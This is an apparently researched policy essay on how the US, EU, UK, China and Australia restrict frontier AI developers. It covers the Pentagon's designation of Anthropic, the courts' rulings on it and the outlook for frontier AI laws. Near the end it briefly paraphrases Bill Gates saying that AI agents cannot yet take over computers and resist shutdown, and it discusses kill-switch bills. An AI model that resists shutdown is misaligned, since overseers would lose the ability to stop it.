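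The hard part of the new bill is deciding what "relies on" means. The American company Anysphere built the main model in its coding tool, Cursor, on a base model from Moonshot. An agency that bought Cursor would be buying a product that relies on a Chinese model, even though an American company trained that model further and sold the product. Congress would also have to decide whether the ban covers an American model trained partly on a Chinese model's answers. Agencies would need suppliers to disclose both kinds of use, because a buyer usually cannot detect them from the finished software.

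### Late launches in the European Union

Companies have also released products late in the EU, or withheld them, without any order to do so.

| Product | Release elsewhere | Arrival in the EU | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | May 2023, in about 180 countries | July 2023 | Talks with privacy regulators |
| Meta AI assistant | April 2024, in over a dozen countries | March 2025, text only | Irish regulator's request to delay training on Europeans' posts |
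| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Competition rules on working with rivals' products |
| OpenAI's Sora video tool | December 2024 | February 2025 | No detailed reason |

Privacy law had the clearest effect. The Irish regulator said in June 2023 that Google had not yet given it enough information about Bard, and Google added privacy notices and controls before launching it in Europe. Apple's explanation is more open to dispute. It said the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, could force it to weaken its users' security by opening its software to competitors. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, called this an admission that Apple's product would disable competition.

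Meta went furthest, declining in 2024 to license its new Llama models that handle images to people and companies based in the EU. It blamed an "unpredictable" regulatory environment, and told Axios that the problem was the GDPR's rules on training with Europeans' data, not the AI Act. Because the models were open-weight, the limit depended on users respecting the licence, which matters much more to a large company with lawyers than to a hobbyist.

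The EU's duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025, so none of these four delays shows how its frontier rules affect launches.

### What people did when they lost access

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied Italy's sudden block of ChatGPT by comparing the GitHub output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. Use of tools for getting around internet blocks rose at the same time, which suggests that many people regained access.

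The size of that loss is doubtful. When Kreitmeir and Raschky repeated the work with over 36,000 users, less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks. The effects were short-lived in both versions, and neither measures what a permanent ban would do.

Longer restrictions have not kept scientists away either. In *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024), Honglin Bao, Mengyi Sun and Misha Teplitskiy searched the abstracts of scientific preprints for words that early versions of ChatGPT overused. They estimated that authors had used the chatbot in about 12.6% of preprints by August 2023, and more often in countries where OpenAI blocked it, including China and Russia. The method detects a style of writing, so it cannot show whether the author in the blocked country or a co-author abroad used ChatGPT.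 But if the blocks had worked well, use in those countries should have been far lower.

### Lawful businesses and everyone else

Country limits set by AI companies work best on businesses that sign contracts, name their owners and fear losing their accounts. A Chinese-owned bank in London, for example, will probably stop using Claude. The limits work less well on laboratories determined to get Claude's answers, which have kept collecting them by the million. They may also cut off a Russian programmer who has left Russia, with no clear explanation.

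Government device bans protect official data but do not apply to private companies. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published an investigation that found that Chinese models are widespread in the American economy but hard to track. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and DoorDash has approved several Chinese model families, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The chairmen proposed extending the ban to federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

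A ban for everyone would be harder. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, warned that it could conflict with constitutional free speech protections because the models are freely available online. Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* reports that he and another analyst preferred to discourage government contractors from using Chinese AI and to publish findings about its security risks. That would influence companies that want federal business, but not criminals who download the same models to attack them.

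Beijing may restrict the supply first. In July it was considering limits on overseas access to China's leading models. American companies that had already downloaded Chinese weights could keep using them but might not get the next version.

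## Pressure on developers without a new law

Governments can change what AI companies do without passing a law or banning a product. As customers, they can attach conditions to contracts or stop buying. In a July 2025 executive order, President Trump told federal agencies to buy only language models that met the order's standards of truthfulness and "ideological neutrality". Companies could still sell other models to other customers. Governments can also ask for a change, as the Irish privacy regulator did when it asked Meta to delay training on Europeans' posts, or threaten to use a stronger power.

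### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human making the decision. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California records that these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the military used Claude.

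In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put similar wording in all its contracts for AI services.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. That 1950 law lets the government require companies to put national defence orders first. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

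Chief executive Dario Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, shortly before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred companies that do business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours.

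Negotiations continued after Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day, Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

### What a supply-chain-risk designation does

Hegseth relied on two laws. Congress passed the older one in 2010 because it feared that hostile suppliers could plant malicious code in military systems. It applies when an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which the Department of Homeland Security later used against DeepSeek, is broader because it applies when "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation.

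A designation lets the Pentagon exclude the supplier from its purchases and stop contractors from using the supplier's products in their Pentagon work, but it does not take the model off the market. The department gave its own offices 180 days to remove Claude.

It can be hard to say where a contractor's Pentagon work ends. A company that makes missile parts might run its payroll on software that uses Claude, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* says it is unclear whether the ban covers such back-office tools. Some contractors may therefore drop Claude entirely, even where the designation doesn't require it.

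| Measure | Who had to stop | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| President's directive | All federal agencies | District court ruled against most of the agencies that followed it |
| Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings | Any company doing business with the military, in all its work | Ruled unlawful; the government conceded it had no statutory basis |
| Designation under the 2010 law | Pentagon and its contractors, for national security systems | Ruled unlawful |
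| Designation under the 2018 law | Pentagon and its contractors, for Pentagon work | In force |

### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in San Francisco and in Washington. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin paused the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, which violated the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand.

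The government's case rested on a four-page memo by Michael. He wrote that Anthropic's risk level had risen partly because the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. He also warned that Anthropic could switch Claude off during a military operation. The government later stopped relying on that claim and did not answer Anthropic's evidence that it cannot reach a deployed model. At a hearing in July, government lawyers argued instead that AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate, Fortune (2026) reported. That concern is reasonable but applies to every supplier's models.

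The federal appeals court in Washington reviewed the designation under the 2018 law and in April refused to pause it. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms had prompted the designation. The judges thought financial harm to one company mattered less than the risk of courts managing military procurement during a war.

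On 25 September the appeals court upheld the designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic manipulates Claude, as the 2018 law uses the term, when it builds in restrictions that stop the model from doing certain tasks. The majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions but held that they were irrelevant, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority also held that the Pentagon could act first and hear Anthropic's objections later.

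The courts mostly agree about the 2010 law, which both read as requiring hostile intent, but they disagree about the Pentagon's motive. The appeals court concluded that the contract dispute caused the exclusion, because the Pentagon had tolerated years of Anthropic's advocacy and kept negotiating. Judge Lin thought the continued talks showed that officials did not really fear sabotage. The contract dispute explains why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why Hegseth tried to stop a defence contractor from using it in unrelated civilian work, especially when he announced that ban in a post accusing Anthropic of "arrogance".

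Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced terms officials disliked. National Law Review gives the example of an ordinary software company that can cut off a customer for not paying.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly important legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings favourable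 to the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in early December, so the designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The Pentagon's strongest argument is that a supplier that adds its own rules gains unelected influence over military decisions. Voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic, and Congress and the courts already limit what the military may do. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December 2025 that it would need to call them for approval for any exception during an operation. If that is accurate, it is a serious practical objection. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the president, accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*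 (2026) that the military cannot depend on a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses.

Anthropic argued, partly on technical grounds, that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons on its own, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI can do with Americans' data. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so the department could have had unrestricted AI without forcing Anthropic to provide it.

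WFMD, a Maryland radio station, reported that the Pentagon has said it does not want to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or use weapons without human involvement. But officials can change their minds, and "lawful" is a weaker limit than it sounds because no federal statute bans autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the department can rewrite it.

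The government is entitled to choose its suppliers, and Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon could stop using Claude. A company is entitled to refuse work it considers unsafe, but it is harder to say how far the government may penalise it for refusing. The democratic argument also applies to Congress, which could decide when the military may use AI for surveillance or lethal force. The Pentagon and its suppliers would then not have to settle the matter in a contract.

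### The restricted launch of GPT-5.6

On 26 June 2026, two weeks after the export order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said his company would release its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to partners approved by the administration. He said the government had asked for this. In *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, Ghaffary and Eastland linked OpenAI's decision to the order against Anthropic.

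No law required OpenAI to agree, but for the customers waiting for GPT-5.6, officials' approval worked much like a licence.

Altman described the preview as a stage before wider access. Bloomberg's report four days later gave no end date and no test that the model had to pass. By 9 September OpenAI had released a newer model, Astra, after submitting it for review under the government's August framework. The limit on GPT-5.6 could therefore have kept OpenAI's best model from the public for 11 weeks at most. Because there is no order to lift, a private request can also end without anyone explaining what changed.

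The government treated Anthropic more harshly than OpenAI. It threatened Anthropic with criminal penalties and cut off models that customers were already using, while OpenAI delayed a new product and kept selling its old ones. This may be partly because officials learned of the Fable 5 jailbreak only after launch. But neither company could have predicted its treatment from a published rule.

### The voluntary commitments of 2023 and 2024

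Earlier government requests were less forceful. In July 2023 the Biden White House persuaded seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, to make eight promises. The promises included testing models before release, protecting unreleased weights and developing ways to mark AI-generated content. Nine more companies joined later. The promises were to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues.

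In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. For protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The public could not check whether those 11 had kept that promise, though they may still have protected their weights well, since the study scored only what companies disclosed.

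The Seoul commitments of May 2024, which the British and South Korean governments organised, were more specific. Sixteen companies from several countries, including China, promised that before a summit in Paris the following February they would publish plans for managing severe risks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. About a dozen companies had published plans by the spring of 2025, but some signatories had not. Few companies specified in their plans what would make them pause, so the promise to stop was hard to test.

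Google's launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 showed how easily companies could dispute such promises. The company published its first safety report on the model about three weeks after making it available. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking its commitments. Google had called the early version "experimental", and the commitments did not specify whether they covered experimental releases.

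Binding laws such as California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act have since replaced parts of the commitments companies made in 2023 and 2024, though testing before release is still voluntary in the United States. The commitments made it easier for legislators to write binding rules, because companies had already accepted many of the same duties. Without binding rules, the commitments gave the public much less assurance.

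### Why companies comply

Anthropic refused the Pentagon in February but made four commitments to the government in June. The difference in what it stood to lose helps explain why. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years to a company that investors valued at $965 billion by the summer. The June order cut off every customer's access to Anthropic's best models.

The designation threatened much more than the contract. Over a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about it, and the company estimated that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The estimate, which Anthropic made for its lawsuit, covers all the measures, not just the one still in force. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian newspaper report, notes that no court has awarded damages on that basis.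 Anthropic still did not give in, which suggests that losing government business is not enough to make a company with many private customers do so. A smaller supplier that sold mainly to the military would have had little choice but to give in.

Developers also need chips, and officials decide whether and how quickly a company gets a licence to send advanced processors to, for example, a data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Data centres need electricity and environmental permits too. Another executive order of July 2025 told federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centres, and a developer in dispute with the White House has reason to worry about losing that help.

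The government's goodwill matters more when a company needs outside investors. Anthropic said on 1 June that it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. The export order came 11 days later, and a long dispute could have frightened investors and delayed the sale. The company listed on Nasdaq on 19 November. The next day Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The government took no new legal step with the remark, but shareholders still had to consider it.

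Companies sometimes comply because they already planned to act that way. OpenAI, for example, slowed Astra under its own safety plan. A company's cooperation is therefore weak evidence that officials coerced it.

### Speed against notice, reasons and review

Informal pressure can act quickly enough to restrict a model before launch, as it did with GPT-5.6. Officials can also drop a request as soon as they are satisfied. A statutory order takes longer but gives the company more protection.

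| | Anthropic's designation | GPT-5.6 request | FRONTIER Act stop order (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | An ultimatum, but no formal chance to answer the risk findings | Private | Normally notice and a chance to fix the problem |
| Reasons | Full determination disclosed after Anthropic sued | No published standard | Evidence disclosed at a hearing; final order published with redactions |
| Review | Federal courts | No formal appeal | Department hearing, then court after a final order |
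| Duration | No end date | Left to officials and OpenAI | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 |

The 2018 law normally gives a supplier notice and 30 days to respond before the government excludes it. Hegseth used an exception for urgent national security needs. Anthropic received a letter on 4 March, but its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) says the full determination did not reach it until 19 March. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that Hegseth had announced his decision four days before formally making it, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They called the reasons that followed a pretext. The urgency is also hard to believe because the talks on 4 March were about a new contract that would have kept Claude in the Pentagon's systems.

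Anthropic could go straight to court, which was one advantage of the designation over the FRONTIER Act's process. Judge Lin blocked the government's measures 23 days after Hegseth signed the designation. Under the bill, a company would normally have to wait up to 45 days for a final order before going to court. But the appeals court took 206 days to rule on the designation that survived.

A company that agrees to a request has even less protection. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that officials may try to persuade private companies but may not coerce them into punishing someone's speech. Weeks later, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, it dismissed a case about government pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs had not shown that officials' requests caused their harm. A customer who could not get GPT-5.6 would have similar trouble proving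 that a government request was the cause. OpenAI could have shown this more easily, but it had little reason to sue a government whose goodwill it needed.

The lack of a standard can also discourage safety measures. The former officials argued that no company can promise safe products if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation. In March the government penalised Anthropic for keeping limits on its model, and in June it cut off two models because it thought a safeguard was too weak. Different departments acted for different reasons, so the decisions do not strictly contradict each other, but another developer could not learn from them how strict its safeguards should be.

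The FRONTIER Act's "exclusive means" clause would not solve this, because the Pentagon's dispute was about contract terms, not catastrophic risk. Congress could amend the 2018 law to require hostile intent, or at least to make officials show an American supplier the evidence before excluding it. A simpler rule would help with requests like the one to OpenAI. Officials could publish the date, the reason and the condition for ending the restriction, withholding only technical details that would help an attacker.

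## Which rules are likely to come next

Officials can restrict a model by request, as they did with GPT-5.6, but a lasting rule for American developers needs a law. Congress can pass one for the whole country, and each state can pass one for companies that do business there. Federal agencies can add regulations only under powers Congress has given them. One state's law can affect users everywhere, since a developer that publishes a safety plan for California has little reason to write a separate one for Ohio.

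### Preemption as a ceiling or a floor

Federal law prevails over state law when the two conflict. Congress can also stop states from legislating on a subject at all, which lawyers call preemption. A federal law that sets a ceiling displaces state rules on its subject, including stricter ones, while a law that sets a floor displaces only weaker rules. If Congress required one outside audit a year and Illinois required two, Illinois could enforce the second audit if the federal law were a floor but not if it were a ceiling.

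A federal floor, which lets states set stricter rules, is hard to apply when a state law is stricter in some places and weaker in others. New York's requirement for detailed safety plans may go beyond the federal minimum, but its rule on reporting stolen model weights is weaker than the FRONTIER Act's. A court that compared the two laws as wholes might strike down the safety plan requirement along with the reporting rule. Federal health-privacy rules avoid this problem by requiring a comparison of individual provisions and defining "more stringent", and Congress could do the same.

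### Pressure on the states

President Trump has tried to override state AI laws without Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year freeze on such laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast). That December, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. The order also told the Commerce Department to list those laws (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*).

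An executive order instructs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state law, but the threat of a lawsuit can still lead a state to change its law. Colorado replaced its 2024 law on AI in decisions such as hiring and lending before any court had ruled on challenges from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC, a privacy group, says the replacement dropped many safety and testing requirements. The order has had less effect on state laws covering frontier models. Illinois passed its audit requirement seven months after Trump signed the order.

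The White House did better in Utah, where Republicans control the legislature. HB 286, proposed by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and developers of popular chatbots to have a plan for protecting children. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 a White House office wrote to the state's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the "unfixable" bill, which then died in the Senate, Broadband Breakfast reported. The letter had no legal force. It probably worked because it came from the legislators' own party, so a similar letter to Democrats in Albany or Sacramento would have little effect.

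Fiefia then won 69.5% of the vote in a June primary against a sitting state senator, so opposing the White House on AI did not end his career. According to Keith, he told a panel on 1 December that he would reintroduce the bill in the coming session. If it passes, Utah would become the fourth state with a frontier AI law and the first of those states under Republican control.

### Section 9 and its rewrite

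Section 9 of the July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their rules for companies that use AI, their protections for minors and control over their own purchases. The summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the clause's targets, but a court could read "new" to cover only duties that states add later, leaving the existing laws in force.

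Section 9 would leave three gaps. It protects anyone who builds or trains a model of any size, but the Act's own duties start above 10^26 operations, so a state could not require a safety plan for a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, and federal law would not require one either. The section also has no start date of its own, while large developers would have a year to publish their first federal plans, so California might be unable to enforce existing plans in the meantime. The post *Congress moves at tech pace* identifies the third gap, which is that the ban on state laws would survive if a court struck down the federal disclosure duties, because nothing in the text ties the two together.

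Trahan's outline of 19 November would largely close all three gaps by making federal rules a minimum that states can exceed, instead of a maximum. If a federal rule were absent or suspended, a stricter state rule would still apply. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan's rewrite would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for the use of AI to develop AI. METR's heavily redacted November assessment of Anthropic shows how hard such an audit would be to publish, but a legal duty could at least get the withheld evidence to the government.

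The rewrite will need a new bill number, because the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and bills it has not passed lapse. Saxena reported that Jay Obernolte, the Republican co-author, said in September that he hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. He has not accepted Trahan's changes, and she may go ahead without him. Democrats may also prefer another text. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) predicted in June that a Democratic House would probably start from the party's own framework. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reported that the leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission said that month that the earlier draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Preemption was the most contested part of that draft, so the rewrite's floor should win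 some of them over.

### The votes in the new Congress

Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in November. They can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, so four Republicans would have to join them. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

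Finding four Republican votes is realistic. Republicans have co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act and the American AI Security Act, and one co-chairs a new House caucus on AI safety. Finding eleven would be much harder. In September, the Republican-controlled Senate blocked a shutdown bill by Republican John Kennedy (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*).

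The incoming committee chairs agree more on the need for AI rules than on what those rules should be. Maria Cantwell, who is in line to lead the Senate Commerce Committee, wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write safety standards, with independent audits before a model's release, MeriTalk reported in October. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that she has opposed a comprehensive override of state laws. In the House, some future chairs are lobbying against a special AI committee because it would take over part of their work. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus as of 4 December on which proposals should go into a final bill or whether it should override state law.

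Congressional committees can investigate without the president's signature. WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas on chip licences, the government's testing centre and the Pentagon's dealings with AI developers. Committee chairs could also demand the unpublished testing framework and the evidence behind the June export order. Both would help Congress write a better law, and publishing them could change how officials act before Congress passes one.

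### Whether the president would sign

Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost. On 29 September he promised to "never stifle" AI's growth, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The legislative framework he published in March opposes any new federal body that would regulate AI broadly, but the FRONTIER Act would create an office that could write rules for AI developers.

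On the day of that promise, however, Trump also signed an accord with the heads of Nvidia and five AI developers. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), the accord calls for each company to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the findings and sees that the company fixes problems. Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* notes that administration officials had previously viewed outside evaluators with suspicion. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and does not specify who picks the auditor. But its text says it "may make sense to codify" these steps, so Trump could sign a bill requiring a yearly audit without contradicting himself.

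He would want a federal limit on state AI rules in return. In June the administration was negotiating to block state AI laws in exchange for federal rules on children's online safety, digital replicas of people and age verification, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026). Democrats have less reason to accept such a trade now. Preemption also faces opposition from both parties in the states, where 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent signed a letter against it in June.

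Congress might compromise on a ceiling that covers only audits and reporting, expires after a few years and leaves laws already passed in place. This compromise would probably have its best chance as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Trump vetoed ten bills in his first term, and Congress overrode only one veto, on the defence bill for 2021. A separate frontier law with a floor will probably not take effect before his second term ends in January 2029.

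### Polls and forecasts

Voters want more regulation, but the polls rarely ask them which kind.

| Poll | What it found | Limits as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Annenberg, early 2026 | 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 53% of Republicans | Covers all AI, not frontier models |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% thought AI had been developing "too fast" | Does not name a remedy |
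| Quinnipiac, autumn 2026 | More than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who back stricter guardrails | "Guardrails" could mean almost anything |
| Alliance for Secure AI, before the November election | 81% wanted candidates who support AI safety | An advocacy group's own poll |
| NBC exit poll, November 2026 | More than half said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their vote | Mixes safety with electricity bills |

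The Annenberg result is most relevant to a veto, because a majority of Republicans agreed. None of the questions shows that voters would punish a senator for preferring a ceiling to a floor.

Most people who follow the legislation closely expect little progress soon. At the December panel, Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive law within 12 months, and EPIC's director, Alan Butler, did not expect a president to sign one in that time. Matt Schruers, the trade-group head who wants a single federal standard, expected some movement but doubted that it would be comprehensive. These three disagree about preemption, which makes their agreement about timing more persuasive than any one forecast. Nat Purser of the audit group AVERI was more hopeful and told AP that the next Congress had "real dealmaking potential".

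### The outlook elsewhere

The European Union already has the broadest powers, so the main question is when it will use them. Companies whose models were on the European market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring software, but not its duties for frontier models. The Commission's case against the social network X under another law took two years to reach a fine. At that pace, the requests for information that the AI Office sent in August 2026 could lead to a first fine in the second half of 2028. Trade pressure could slow this, since Trump has threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considers unfair to American companies.

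Britain is less likely than not to pass a law on frontier AI models by the end of 2028. The Labour government promised in July 2024 to seek legislation on the most powerful models, yet UK AISI still depends on developers' cooperation. Ministers have reason to wait because they could lose early access to American models under a compulsory regime. But the government has a large majority and need not hold an election until 2029, so it could act quickly after an attack on, for example, a British hospital.

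Australia will probably be the next country to impose a new duty on frontier developers. In December 2025, its national AI plan dropped earlier proposals for mandatory guardrails. The Medicare breach led the government to reverse course, and it now plans compulsory reporting and a new regulator. Labor has a majority in the lower house and can pass bills in the Senate with the Greens. OpenAI and Anthropic, the most likely opponents of a reporting law, support one. The regulator will take longer to set up because it needs staff, money and a definition of what it regulates.

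China can move fastest because its internet regulator issues binding measures without waiting for the legislature. Its chatbot rules were first drafted in April 2023 and took effect that August. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to better monitoring of AI risks, which gives regulators a basis for further rules. The most likely additions are stricter duties for AI agents and limits on foreign access to leading models. American-style outside audits are unlikely because officials already inspect developers directly.

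### The forms of rule, ranked

The ranking below covers new rules that would bind frontier developers or their chip suppliers in the United States by December 2028.

| Rank | Rule | Likelihood | Event that would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Published safety plans and incident reports | Almost certain | A ruling that the duties are unconstitutional forced speech |
| 2 | Tighter limits on chips for Chinese companies | Very likely | A trade agreement with Beijing |
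| 3 | Yearly compliance audits | Likely | A federal ceiling, or a large developer suing Illinois |
| 4 | A federal law for stopping a dangerous model | Less likely than not | An AI incident that kills people |
| 5 | Compulsory government testing before release | Unlikely | A leading developer leaving the voluntary programme |
| 6 | Licensed reviews of whether precautions are adequate | Very unlikely before 2029 | A deal on the FRONTIER Act early in 2027 with shorter deadlines |
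| 7 | A pause in frontier training | Remote | Several leading developers jointly asking for one |

Publication and reporting rules are likely to come first because New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and needs no further vote. Courts could still strike such rules down. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably could not force social media companies to report how they define categories such as hate speech. Safety plans contain more fact and less contested opinion, so requirements to publish them have a better chance of surviving. So far, developers have shown more interest in shaping these laws than in suing.

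The chip limits rank second because November's interim rule on rented chips is already in force, and the leaders of both parties in the House support adding further limits to this year's defence bill. Trump could still loosen the rule in a deal with China, as he loosened the rules on Nvidia's chips in 2025.

Audits in Illinois are set to begin on 1 January 2028. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed that law, so a lawsuit from either would be an awkward reversal, though a developer that did not back it could sue. A shortage of qualified auditors is a more likely problem than a lawsuit, and would probably lead to thin reports rather than a cancelled requirement.

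A stop-order law has support in both parties and a strong argument behind it. After the June export order, the Institute for Law & AI wrote that Congress should replace improvised and legally doubtful action with a statute as soon as possible. But Democrats would be giving the power to a Commerce Secretary they are investigating over chip sales, and the FRONTIER Act would limit the president's freedom to use other laws, so either side could decide it is better off without a stop-order law. Bill Gates has also dismissed the debate over kill switches, arguing that agents cannot yet take over computers and resist shutdown, and that lawmakers should require monitoring instead. A deadly incident would weaken all of these objections.

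Compulsory testing before release conflicts with the president's June order, which rules out mandatory preclearance. In November Representative Josh Gottheimer called the choice between mandatory and voluntary safeguards a central disagreement in AI policy, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His case for mandatory reviews is harder to make while the leading companies take part in the voluntary programme. If one of them withdrew and then released a model that criminals used in a major attack, Republicans would find the voluntary approach difficult to defend.

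Licensed reviews rank low mainly because the deadlines in the July bill would probably push the first report into 2029.

A pause on AI development has sponsors in Congress but is far short of the votes it needs to pass. Bills from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would halt work on models trained with more than 10^25 operations until a new federal department had staff and safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. They would also ban superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some reckless violations. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk all called for some form of slowdown, but none of them has endorsed these bills.
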